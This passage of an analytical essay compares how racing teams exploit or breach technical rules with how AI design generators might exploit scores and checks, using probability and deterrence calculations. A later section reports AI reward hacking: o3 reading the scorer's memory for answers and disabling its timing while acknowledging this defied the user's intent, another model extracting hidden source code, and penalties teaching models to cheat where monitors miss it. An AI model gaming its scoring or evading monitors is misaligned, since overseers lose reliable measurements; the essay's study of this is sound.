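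A team on the baseline can therefore simulate 12,000 new shapes a year. One unit of computing is one processor core running at 1 gigahertz for an hour, so 6 million units equal 2 million core-hours at 3 gigahertz, or about 1,000 core-hours per shape.

The FIA has tried to stop teams from stretching this allowance. A team may not extract independent results for several parts from one simulated shape, or adjust the simulated airflow to imitate a shape that it has not counted. Machine learning on simulation results also counts as restricted simulation. But the numerical limits apply to the shapes and computing that go through the flow solver, so it is unclear how officials would count a trained model's predictions for 10,000 shapes that nobody had simulated. The FIA's general definition covers any numerical simulation used to infer the forces on a car, which probably includes these predictions.

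Teams also have limited time for design. They must stop design work and simulation for about two weeks in summer and for nine days from Christmas Eve. RaceFans' *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs* (2023) reported that the FIA had also barred wind-tunnel work on the 2026 cars until January 2025.

With so few tests, a team has to choose shapes that its engineers already expect to work, and they base those expectations on their training and on earlier cars. Habit probably rules out far more designs than the cost cap does. An engineer is also unlikely to use a wind-tunnel run on a shape he would be embarrassed to explain to his colleagues.

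### Large, but nowhere near exhaustive

A machine can evaluate many more designs than a racing team can, but it cannot evaluate every possible design. If a design has 100 parameters with 10 possible settings each, there are $10^{100}$ possible designs. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

Real design problems easily get this big. Engineers who use AI to design parts for radio circuits often divide a small area into square tiles and let the software fill each tile with metal or leave it empty. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows $2^{324}$ layouts, or about $3 \times 10^{97}$.

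Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, used a smaller grid of 13 by 13 tiles, which still allows about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$ layouts. They simulated 100,000 random layouts, rotated and mirrored them to make 400,000 examples, and trained a neural network to predict how a layout would respond to radio signals. Training took eight hours on one consumer graphics card. A genetic algorithm then searched for a good filter, using the network's predictions to score candidates.

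Those 100,000 simulations would use up more than eight years of a baseline Formula One team's allowance, although simulating a patch of metal tiles takes much less computation than simulating a car. They also cover a negligible fraction of the possible layouts.

Newer generators produce designs directly. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates candidate two-layer circuit boards in seconds. At five seconds each, one machine would need 58 days to produce a million candidates, and a thousand machines would need less than an hour and a half.

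### The chance of hitting an exploit

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 contains an exploit, meaning a loophole or a scoring flaw that raises its score. If the trials are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one exploit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n/100{,}000}.$$

| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 12,000 (a baseline team's simulated shapes in a year) | 11% |
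| 124,800 (the same for all eleven teams in 2026) | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If racing teams drew shapes at random, a single team would probably miss the exploit, but all the teams together would probably find it. A million random trials would find it about ten times.

Trials are rarely independent, though. If a generator produces a million slight variations on three basic shapes, it may have made only a handful of independent attempts. But dependence can also help, because a search that builds on its own successes can reach designs that random sampling would almost never find.

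If the air tank's wall between the inspector's six marked points is divided into 20 sections, each either thick or thin, only one random tank in 1,048,576 has all 20 sections thin. But each thin section saves steel and improves the score, so a search that thins one section at a time and keeps every improvement needs only 20 steps to make them all thin.

A search in small steps works only if each step improves the result. The Volkswagen software needed two parts, one to detect the test and one to change how the engine ran. Detecting the test brings no benefit by itself, and an engine that always runs with high emissions fails the test, so a search in small steps has no improvement to follow towards the combination. The engineers could foresee what the two parts would do together before they had built either.

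### Choosing winners with a noisy score

A large search also makes errors in the score matter more. As before, a design's score is its real quality plus the simulator's error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$.

Let $m_n$ be the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 4.86 for a million. The best of $n$ designs has an expected score of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, or $m_n/\sqrt{2}$.

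| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Expected real quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The larger search still finds a better design, so under these assumptions noise alone is no reason to stop early. The larger search becomes dangerous when someone treats the score as a measurement of real quality. Suppose a tank is safe only if its real quality is at least 5. The best of 100 designs scores about 3.5, and the engineer sees that it isn't good enough. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and appears to pass comfortably, although its real quality is probably about 3.4.

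A more accurate simulator helps a great deal. Halving the standard deviation of its error lowers the expected error of the top-scoring design in a million to 1.1 and raises that design's expected quality above 4.3.

Racing teams can also choose a design because a test overrates it, since their wind-tunnel models may be no larger than 60 per cent of full size and the air may move no faster than 50 metres per second. But they find out at the track, usually within months. Dreossi and colleagues report that their circuit-board generator's designs came within 0.77 decibels of the target on average, but a trained model predicted the designs' responses, so this figure leaves out the model's own error. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which describes another such generator, warns that simulation error remains and that the method is not sufficient validation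 for manufacturing or safety-critical use.

Assuming normal errors is also fairly optimistic, because very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed one. As a crude example, suppose that the simulator in the table also fails completely on one design in 100,000 and adds 20 to that design's score.

The highest-scoring of 100 designs will almost never be one of these failures, so its expected quality remains about 1.8. A million designs include about ten failures, which rank roughly in the top ten. The winner is then the highest-scoring of about ten otherwise ordinary designs, and its expected quality is only about 1.1, even though the search covered 10,000 times as many designs.

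*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) provides theoretical support for this. It examines how a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. The correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero only very slowly as the measure is maximised if the discrepancy between them is normally distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing the measure higher makes the real outcome worse.

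An experiment in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) selected the best-scoring of up to 65,536 artificial candidates and repeated this 100 times. In most versions the true value varied twice as much as the error, which should favour the search. With normal error, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With heavy-tailed distributions, over-optimisation occurred. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the true value never rose much above zero, so selection achieved almost nothing.

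*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that taking the best of $n$ samples avoids the severe form of the problem if the scores are sub-Weibull. Such scores can have heavier tails than a normal distribution but not power-law tails, so the highest score can grow only about as fast as some power of $\log n$.

The danger therefore depends on how a particular simulator fails. Its average error does not show this, because a simulator that is accurate on nearly every design may still be wildly wrong about a few. The controller that did well in the imitation video game but not in the real one suggests that some learned simulators do fail this badly.

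### Engineers know where to look

Racing engineers search less blindly than the calculations so far assume, because they read the rules and look for weak points. For example, an engineer who reads that officials will measure an engine "at ambient temperature" can start by considering how the engine might differ when hot, without using any wind-tunnel runs.

Suppose one in 50 of the ideas an engineer gets this way leads to a working loophole. Then 100 ideas give an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. A generator with a success rate of one in 100,000 would need about 200,000 candidates for the same chance. The chance depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and racing teams make few attempts but have a high success rate.

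A generator trained on human designs may also stay close to them, since its training examples come from engineers with ordinary habits. The operator can sometimes ask for conventional designs directly. The generator that Dreossi and colleagues built accepts a reference layout, and *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a conference paper by the Princeton engineer Kaushik Sengupta whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If conventionality is a setting, however, people will be tempted to turn it down whenever strange designs score better.

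Further optimisation can also lead a system to depart from convention. Dharna and colleagues include an account by David Silver, one of the developers of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered all the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

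Reading the rules is no longer a purely human advantage, since language models recovered 61 per cent of historical patches in the SocioHack experiments. A generator built around such a model could make many attempts and have a high success rate.

### Radio parts that experts did not recognise

Radio hardware is a good test of whether machine search stays near conventional designs, because engineers have built and measured some of the designs it produced. Radio chips need passive structures, which are pieces of metal that match, combine, split or filter signals. Designers have traditionally picked textbook shapes for these and adjusted the dimensions.

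In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues used deep learning to design passive chip components without fixed templates. A foundry made the chips in a 90-nanometre process, according to *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?*, a blog post by the engineering software company MathWorks. Sengupta, who led the project, said of its designs in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". SciTechDaily reported that the system also makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

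The 13-by-13 filter is easier to judge because Zhou and colleagues made it as a small circuit board and tested it. It passed signals up to 7 gigahertz with a loss below 0.36 decibels, so at least 92 per cent of their power got through. Above 9.5 gigahertz it suppressed signals by more than 20 decibels, letting through less than 1 per cent of their power. The measurements agreed closely with the simulation. The search, guided by the neural network's scores, had therefore found a filter that worked, so this was not reward hacking.

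They then moved a mostly glass probe over the board to map its electric field. At frequencies that the filter lets through, the field followed a continuous path from input to output, partly through tiles that touch only at their corners. Near the cut-off, standing waves appeared, which the researchers said partly resembled those in a conventional filter made from coupled lines. The physics turned out to be less strange than the layout looks, but it took a field scanner to show this. They did not compare the filter with a human design of the same size, so the result shows only that an unfamiliar layout can work well, not that it works better.

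Machines may also help people to inspect such parts. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 tile layouts as plain text, with no calculator or simulator. It worked out how the metal was connected in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated tile. It was much worse at inferring what the parts were for. It estimated the frequency to within 15 per cent for only three of the eight layouts that a genetic algorithm had designed for a particular frequency.

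The model then tried to repair seven designs that missed their specification. It could change at most 12 tiles in each and was given five simulations of its attempts. All seven improved, and five met the specification. In one case it changed two tiles, which disconnected a metal plate from the ground and joined it to the signal path. The simulated loss fell from 0.80 to 0.46 decibels, close to the 0.42 that the model had predicted. But these were single runs, no parts were manufactured, and Zhou and Sengupta did not check whether a simple search with the same number of simulations would have done as well.

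These parts are evidence that machine search reaches designs that experts would not have drawn and cannot easily explain. That would already be a problem for a rule meant to keep designs inspectable. The parts are not loopholes, though, because nobody had held them to a conformance rule that they could defeat. They are also weaker evidence about generators trained on human drawings, because the filter's neural network learned from random layouts, which gave it no human habits to imitate.

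### Limits that nobody writes down

Engineers also reject designs for reasons that appear in no rulebook. In racing, some of these reasons concern the driver's safety, although the FIA rules cover much of it. They include crash tests for the survival cell around the driver, load tests for the headrest and the roll structure, and articles on harnesses and driver cooling. The October 2024 issue of the FIA's *Technical Regulations* (2024) also has articles headed "Dangerous construction" and "New systems or technologies", which suggests that the FIA did not expect its specific tests to cover every hazard.

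Engineers know far more about drivers than any such list contains. A driver has to see the next corner, breathe, reach the switches and think clearly after an hour in the heat. An engineer who saw that a new duct would blow hot air into the driver's face would drop the idea without looking for a rule against it. The engineer also knows the driver and would have to answer for any injury.

A generator that does not model people has no such reasons to reject a design. In the room heater, for example, narrow slots in the casing might speed up the air and carry away more heat, but also produce a loud whistle. Nobody wrote a rule about whistling, because no engineer would knowingly submit a heater too loud to sit beside, so the generator would not count the whistle against the design.

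The rule-writer can add a noise limit, and then perhaps a rule against putting the only switch behind the hottest panel, but the list of such rules is endless. Rule-writers leave them out because they expect a person to do the designing, so a rulebook that works well for human engineers may still allow many bad designs that no human engineer would propose.

Human restraint is not reliable either. The engineers who wrote the Volkswagen software presumably knew that people would breathe the exhaust. Common sense gives people a reason to reject a harmful design, but pressure to meet a target can outweigh it.

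However, ignorance of people also makes the generator worse at aiming its search, because guessing where a rule is weak often depends on guessing what its author had in mind. A developer who gives the generator enough knowledge to supply the missing common sense may also help it find weak wording. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the developer trains the generator to do with that knowledge.

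### Where racing is too mild a guide, and where too harsh

Racing will understate how much machines exploit rules when candidate designs take little compute to evaluate, the score comes from a simulator with occasional gross errors, and nobody tests the winning design in real conditions. It will also understate this when an exploit improves the score a little at each step, as with the tank, or when the rules depend on common sense that the generator lacks. All these conditions could easily hold for a generator that designs small mass-produced parts.

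Racing will overstate how much AI design generators will exploit loopholes when each candidate needs a week of simulation or a physical prototype, because the generator then gets no more attempts than a racing team. It will also overstate this when the generator is restricted to minor variations on conventional designs. A generator that cannot read the rules will also tend to miss tricks that help only once several parts are in place, which a good racing engineer might find in an afternoon.

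The FIA limits search to keep the racing close, but a design office could do the same for safety, and it might lose less quality than expected. In the two calculations above, cutting the search from a million candidates to 10,000 lowers the winner's expected quality from 3.4 to 2.7 and the chance of meeting a one-in-100,000 exploit from near certainty to about 10 per cent. The smaller search would not protect against an exploit that occurs in one candidate in a hundred, or against the thin-walled tank, which a step-by-step search reaches in 20 moves.

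## Penalties, reputation and repeated seasons

A generator that reaches the thin-walled tank in 20 moves will submit it. When a racing team finds a way round a limit, people still decide whether to race it, knowing they will face the same officials and rivals next year. Generators have no career to protect, so it is reasonable to expect them to commit concealed breaches more freely than engineers do. The argument is much weaker for loopholes, because racing does little to punish them.

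### When a breach pays

Suppose that a concealed breach is worth $g$ to a team in a season. With probability $p$, officials detect it, impose a penalty $S$ and exclude the team for good, which costs it $v$ for every later season. The team gives next season a weight of $\delta$ relative to this one, the season after that $\delta^2$, and so on, where $\delta$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The lost seasons are therefore worth

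$$\delta v + \delta^2 v + \delta^3 v + \dots = \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta},$$

and the threat deters the breach if

$$g < p\left(S + \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}\right).$$

Suppose $g=10$, $p=0.2$, $S=15$ and $v=10$. At $\delta=0.9$, the lost seasons are worth 90, so a team that is caught loses 105 in total. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected loss is 21, which is more than $g$, so the team complies. A team that cares only about the current season has $\delta=0$ and an expected loss of 3, which is less than $g$, so it cheats. Teams switch from cheating to complying at a $\delta$ of about 0.78.

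The same condition applies to a team that plans to cheat every season until someone catches it. If the current season is also worth 10, a patient team collects 100 in total by complying and can expect about 61 if it keeps cheating.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises an idea that the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968: rational actors comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of a violation. On this view, compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and the wording of the rule should make no difference.

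The assumption of permanent exclusion matters a great deal, because if the officials ban the team for only one season, it loses $\delta v$ instead of the whole series.

| Weight on the future, $\delta$ | Expected loss, permanent exclusion | Expected loss, one-season ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 4.8 |

When the gain is 10, only the patient team facing permanent exclusion complies. To deter the same team with a one-season ban instead, the officials would have to raise $S$ above 41 or the chance of detection above about 42 per cent. Raising the chance of detection is easier when rivals are watching too.

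### Toyota's restrictor

The clearest documented breach comes from rallying, which the FIA also governs. In 1995, top rally cars had to draw their air through a restrictor, a narrow ring that limits the air reaching the turbocharger and therefore the engine's power. RallySport Magazine lists three reasons why a scrutineer failed a Toyota's restrictor after the Catalunya Rally that October. The restrictor could change position without anyone touching the official seals, air could enter the engine without passing through it, and it could sit further from the turbine than the permitted 50 millimetres.

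A hose covered the whole assembly, and three clips held the hose in place. Tightening one of the clips with a special tool pulled the restrictor outwards against a spring and opened a 5-millimetre gap, which let extra air in behind the ring. Anyone inspecting the restrictor had to undo the clips, and the spring then pushed it back to its legal position, so the inspection itself concealed the breach. Motor Sport's *The Greatest drivers of the century* puts the gain at about 25 per cent more air, or 50 horsepower.

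The FIA took away all the Toyota team's points for 1995 and suspended it for 12 months. According to The Independent's *Toyota team pick up a one-year ban*, Toyota's representatives did not contest that the part was illegal. They said people at "a certain level of the team" had made the decision without management's knowledge. Max Mosley, the FIA's president, replied that the team had to take responsibility anyway. The parent company did not have to appear, because Mosley saw no reason to think it knew. A chronology in Motor Sport records that the team had dropped its chief engineer four days before the ruling and that Toyota later told it not to appeal.

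Motor Sport's *1995 RAC Rally report* says the illegal parts were on "two (at least)" of the cars. The classic-car dealer Girardo & Co. calls how the team got caught one of the sport's biggest mysteries. One clue is that Tommi Mäkinen, driving for Mitsubishi, had started a stage in Australia side by side with a Toyota and seen it pull 25 metres ahead on a short straight. Nicky Grist, the Toyota's co-driver, later thought the team might not have been caught if it had not used the device on that stage, which was on live television. A team can therefore affect $p$ by how freely it uses an advantage.

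The team may also have expected a smaller $S$. *Benetton defense fails in rally world* (1995) compares Toyota's plea with the one Benetton's Formula One team made a year earlier. It reports that Benetton admitted an illegal change to its refuelling equipment, that the FIA accepted that a junior employee had made it, and that the matter ended in a secret deal on management changes. Ove Andersson, who ran the Toyota team, admitted that it had been "up to no good" but complained that a Formula One team would lose the points for one race and be back the following week.

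The ban then hurt Toyota less than it appeared to. In DirtFish's *Inside Toyota's banned 1996 season*, former team members say the same model of car kept competing under the names of importers and other teams, and finished on the podium three times in nine rounds. Engineers used the quieter year to develop the next car, and Toyota won the manufacturers' title in 1999. The driver Armin Schwarz recalled sympathy from the other teams and no distrust. He is hardly neutral, but Motor Sport reported at the time that even rival teams thought the sentence far too severe. Mäkinen later ran Toyota's rally team.

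Toyota's case therefore looks more like the right-hand column of the table than the middle one, and even there the team kept part of $v$. The people involved also went ahead with the breach despite whatever penalty they expected. The relevant $\delta$ is that of whoever makes the decision, and an engineer may be worried about keeping his job for the next few months even if the company plans for decades.

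### A settlement with no published terms

The other case ended without a finding of guilt. In 2019, the FIA investigated Ferrari's Formula One engine, by most estimates the sport's most powerful at the time. The FIA (2020) announced on 28 February that it had finished its analysis and reached a settlement, whose details would "remain between the parties". The FIA disclosed only some technical commitments, including help with monitoring all manufacturers' engines.

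Seven rival teams objected to the settlement. On 5 March, the FIA (2020) replied that its investigation had raised suspicions that Ferrari's engine did not always stay within the rules. Ferrari firmly denied this. The FIA was "not fully satisfied" but did not think it could prove a breach, and it wanted to avoid long litigation with an uncertain outcome. It called the settlement "effective and dissuasive".

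Outsiders could not judge that description. Jean Todt, then the FIA's president, told Autosport that the FIA had sanctioned Ferrari, but that Ferrari opposed publishing the sanction. Mattia Binotto, Ferrari's team principal, said disclosure would compromise the company's intellectual property, according to *Ferrari still blocking release of FIA engine settlement details*, which also reports that the FIA applied no retrospective penalties. In *Todt wanted Ferrari to reveal secret agreement* (2020), Todt said Ferrari had admitted nothing, and that the FIA had a few engineers to deal with teams that had several hundred each. He agreed that doubts about the engine would always remain.

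The engine's later loss of power is suggestive. For 2020, the FIA required a second device to measure fuel flow and issued directives about how engines could use fuel. The Race's *Picking through the wreckage of Ferrari's 2020 F1 humiliation* estimated that Ferrari lost about 65 horsepower, going from 25 more than the field to over 40 less. The team finished sixth, its worst season since 1980. The Race's *How Ferrari's 2020 design has caused a perfect storm* reported that the car went from fastest to slowest through the speed trap in Austria, where it was 13 kilometres per hour slower than the year before.

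But the new car also had more drag, as Binotto acknowledged, and an unstable rear end. Even if the directives caused the whole loss of power, they might have closed a loophole that Ferrari had been using legally. The public record is not enough to establish whether the 2019 engine was a concealed breach, a loophole or neither.

The case shows that $p$ in the formula must be the chance that officials both detect a breach and can prove it. If they suspect half of all breaches and can prove two in five of those, $p$ is only 0.2. The FIA's public measures made a future breach harder to hide and removed whatever advantage the suspected practice gave. Other teams could not quantify $S$, so they could not tell whether the settlement should deter them.

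### Why a loophole is different

A team that uses a loophole has broken no rule, so officials have nothing to punish. The worst they can usually do is to patch the rule, perhaps in mid-season, and leave the team to pay for new parts. Call that cost $c$. The team will use the loophole if

$$g > p\,c,$$

where $p$ is now the chance of a patch. With $g=10$, $p=0.2$ and $c=15$, the expected cost is 3. The weight on the future has dropped out, because the team will still be racing next year whatever happens. The patient team that would never risk the breach uses the loophole without hesitation.

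A team's reputation may even improve when it exploits a loophole. Jalopnik's *How The Best Racing Cheat Of All Time Worked* calls the devious ways teams look for an advantage part of what makes racing great. Engineers often admire a rival's clever reading of the rules, and a designer known for such readings presumably finds work more easily. Any value in this admiration belongs on the same side of the inequality as $g$.

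People sometimes admire breaches as well as loopholes. Mosley called Toyota's restrictor the "most sophisticated and ingenious device" he had seen in 30 years of motorsport, and then suspended the team. But teams accused of a breach behave as though the accusation could hurt them. Toyota's management said it had not known about the device, and Ferrari denied any breach. A team that uses a loophole can defend it as legal, as Mercedes did when rivals complained about its 2026 engine.

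So machines' lack of a reputation matters little for loopholes, because reputation barely restrains racing engineers, who exploit loopholes all the time. It matters much more for concealed breaches. Most engineers would be ashamed to submit something like the tank with filler behind its steel, but a generator whose score rises with the filler has no equivalent restraint, so inspection has to stop the breaches that shame and fear would have prevented.

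Racing is a special case because its spectators enjoy clever loopholes. An engineer whose air tanks met the written rule and then burst would lose his customers, and might not be able to face them even if no court found against him. Outside racing, reputation probably discourages dangerous loopholes, and a firm that replaces such an engineer with a generator loses some of that protection. Anyone who predicts generators' behavior from racing will miss this loss, because reputation never restrained racing teams much.

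### Who has a reputation to lose

A generator has no reputation to protect, but the people who sell it, use it and certify its designs do. Its developer sells it to many clients and would suffer if it became known for dangerous designs. The firm that uses it puts its own name on the product. A certifying engineer may have to sign a statement that the design is safe, and could lose the right to practise. The threat of disgrace still deters all of them from letting a bad design through, provided they can recognise it and stop it.

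The developer seldom sees a particular tank, though. The firm sees it but may not understand it, and the certifying engineer may have only an afternoon to check a design that the machine took a million trials to produce. Each of the three can also plausibly blame the other two.

Suppose the expected loss from a concealed breach is 21, as for the patient team above, and the three share it equally, so each expects to lose 7. If the firm keeps the whole gain of 10, it expects a net gain of 3 from accepting the design, although the three together expect a net loss of 11. Putting the full loss on the firm would lead it to reject the design. The FIA did much the same when it held the whole Toyota team responsible for a choice that some of its members had made.

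Mosley's refusal to accept ignorance as an excuse is even more relevant to generators than to racing teams. Not knowing about a breach is a convenient defence for a racing team's management, but for a firm using a generator it would very often be true. If penalties apply only to people who knew about a breach, the firm does better by not inspecting its products. If the firm is liable either way, it has a reason to inspect them, for example by sawing a few tanks in half, before selling any.

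### Penalties during training

Developers can penalise the generator itself. They often call this punishment, which makes it sound more like a racing ban than it is. In a common form of training, the generator produces many designs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's internal parameters to make designs with above-average scores more likely. A penalty is a deduction from the score. It changes which designs the generator tends to produce, even if the generator has no information about the deduction.

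Suppose, using the numbers from the racing example, that filler adds 10 points to a tank's score, and that the checker detects it one time in five and deducts 15. A thousand tanks with filler gain 10,000 points and lose about 3,000, an average advantage of 7 points each, so training makes filler more common. This is the same average the impatient team calculates, but in training it results from sampling many designs, without anyone calculating it. A design that loses points does not stop the generator from producing the next, so there is no term for later seasons unless the developer adds one.

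A deduction of 60 would turn the average advantage into a loss of 2 points, and filler would become rarer. The developer can impose this deduction without a hearing or complaints that it is too harsh. But a legitimate tank that the checker wrongly flags also loses 60 points, and the generator will learn to avoid legitimate designs of that kind.

A penalty deters only someone who can foresee it. An engineer can read a rule, imagine a breach that nobody has committed, and decide against it because of the possible penalty. Training can penalise a generator only for designs it has produced, although what it learns from them may carry over to similar designs. Once training has ended and the parameters are fixed, announcing a heavier penalty has no effect on a generator that takes only dimensions and loads as input.

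A generator built on a language model is an intermediate case, because an operator can describe the penalty in its instructions. The early evidence on whether that deters it is not very encouraging. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models played a repeated game in which players decide how much to contribute. Adding a stage in which they could punish one another slightly lowered contributions instead of sustaining them. The punishment a model received in one round also had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave out in the next. These were games between models, so they are only distant evidence about engineering rules.

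Penalties in training also have limits. In the SocioHack experiments, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that training-time regularisers often closed only shallow exploits. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can also teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that when the monitor finds an exploit, the developer should patch the scoring program instead of punishing the model. This is more like adding the second fuel meter than imposing the ban.

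### Models that recognised the user's intent

METR, which tests what AI models can do, has the best-known evidence that a model can recognise cheating and still do it. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3, working as an agent that could write and run programs, to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled the step the scorer needed to time it properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

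On some other tasks, o3 reliably classified its exploits as what the user wanted, so it did not always identify them as exploits. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs by an early version of o3 on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the second set overall, possibly because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

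Prompts meant to discourage reward hacking made little difference. On one task, METR ran each of several prompts 20 times and counted how often o3 began by describing a plan to reward hack. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 described such a plan in 16 of 20 runs. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it did so in 19, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it did so in 14.

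METR had also given its tasks to people and paid them more for better scores. It knew of only one case in which a person had exploited a task as the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw that too, but they mostly did not cheat despite the financial incentive. o3 had nothing to gain from a higher score, because METR's scores did not feed back into its training. METR took its exploits as evidence of what it had already learned in training. If so, comparing $g$ with an expected penalty is the wrong way to describe o3's behavior, and threatening a larger penalty might have worked no better than the polite request did.

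A year later, cheating made a headline measurement nearly useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

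| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. A firm that measured its design generator by the number of accepted designs would face the same ambiguity, since the count depends on whether the firm treats accepted loopholes as successes.

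These findings concern general agents that can open files, run commands and sometimes alter the program that scores them. A restricted design generator that outputs only the dimensions of a tank cannot do any of that, so METR's rates are almost no help in predicting how often it would exploit a rule. A narrower finding does carry over to generators built around a language model, which may be able to explain a rule's purpose and still produce designs that don't respect it.

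There is also evidence that such conduct can be reduced quite easily. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small language models on arithmetic puzzles with a scoring flaw, and added an instruction to the training prompts that pointed to the flaw. Both models exploited it in nearly every training run, but almost stopped when tested without the instruction. They had apparently learned to exploit the flaw when told to, rather than as a general habit. The evidence covers only two small models and one kind of puzzle, and a similar instruction might bring the exploit back.

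METR likewise thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rates of cheating it observes, and accepts that more training in following users' instructions, across more varied settings, might be enough to stop it. None of this is deterrence in Becker's sense. The wording changed what the small models did while the penalty stayed the same, which should not happen under his account.

Researchers could test deterrence on a design generator with fairly little effort by adapting a method from programming. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 small coding tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. An agent that passes all five has therefore either edited the tests or written a special case for the contradictory one. ImpossibleBench, an earlier set of impossible tasks, works the same way, and *Truthgate* (2026)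 notes that leading models often passed them.

For the air tank, the rule would require 4 millimetres of steel everywhere, the checker would gauge only the six marked points, and the weight limit would be too low for any tank that obeyed the rule. Every accepted tank would therefore be a concealed breach, and the only honest answer would be that the job is impossible. The experimenters could run the brief with no stated penalty, a small one and a ruinous one, much as *BAITBENCH* (2026) runs its tasks with and without a written warning against shortcuts. If the number of accepted tanks stayed the same at every penalty, the threats would not be deterring the generator, and the firm would do better to buy a gauge that measures the whole wall.

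## Inspection by rivals

A thickness gauge finds only thin walls, even if it measures the whole wall. In racing, every team also studies the other teams' cars, which can reveal faults that no official thought to measure. The teams' engineers do the same work as their rivals, so they can often tell when a car is faster than the usual explanations allow. Teams also lose places when a rival gains an advantage, so they have a reason to pay their engineers to look.

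Rival teams photograph each other's cars and compare speeds from the timing data, much as Tommi Mäkinen noticed the Toyota pulling away from him on a short straight. They also hire each other's engineers, who bring what they know with them. Marcin Budkowski, who represented Renault in the brake-duct case below, had run the FIA's Formula One technical department.

A team that suspects a rival can file a protest, a formal complaint that the rival's car or conduct breaks the rules. It can also ask the FIA in writing whether a practice is legal, or press for a rule change. In the deterrence formula, these actions raise the chance that officials detect a breach and can prove it.

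### Renault and the brake ducts

On 12 July 2020, after the Styrian Grand Prix, Renault protested against both Racing Point cars. It claimed that their brake ducts, which carry cooling air to the brakes, were nearly identical to those on the 2019 Mercedes. The stewards, who judge such cases, set out the evidence and their reasoning in a decision the FIA (2020) published on 7 August.

Until the end of 2019, teams could share brake-duct designs. From 2020 the ducts were "listed parts", which each team has to design for itself. The FIA reclassified them because their small winglets had a large effect on the airflow around the car, and it thought teams should not supply such parts to each other.

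Renault argued that Racing Point's ducts matched Mercedes' even on internal surfaces, which no photograph would show. Renault could not prove where the shapes came from, but the stewards had the power to investigate. They had FIA engineers seal and impound Racing Point's ducts, and ordered Mercedes to hand over its own. The engineers scanned both sets and compared the two teams' computer models. The rules also required Racing Point to show that its car complied, so Renault did not carry the whole burden of proof.

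Racing Point received Mercedes' computer models of its front and rear ducts on ten dates between November 2018 and October 2019, which was legal at the time. It used the front ducts on its 2019 car and refined them during that season. It first used the rear ducts when it designed the 2020 car, copying their shapes into a new computer model. The FIA's engineers compared this to using tracing paper.

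In its defence, Racing Point pointed out that the rules did not define "design". It said that the Mercedes models were merely data for the first of five stages, and that it had made some 883 drawings of its own. The engineers replied that even a small change needs a new drawing, and that the shape of the surface matters most in an aerodynamic part. The stewards concluded that Mercedes was the principal designer of the rear ducts, but accepted the front ones because of the work that Racing Point had done on them in 2019. (One of their numbered conclusions names the front ducts as the illegal ones, apparently by mistake.)

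The stewards fined Racing Point €400,000 and deducted 15 points from its total in the constructors' championship. They issued only reprimands for the two later races that Renault had also protested. The drivers kept their points. The stewards let the team keep its ducts because they thought it unrealistic to make engineers "unlearn" what they knew. They found no deliberate intent and returned Renault's protest fees.

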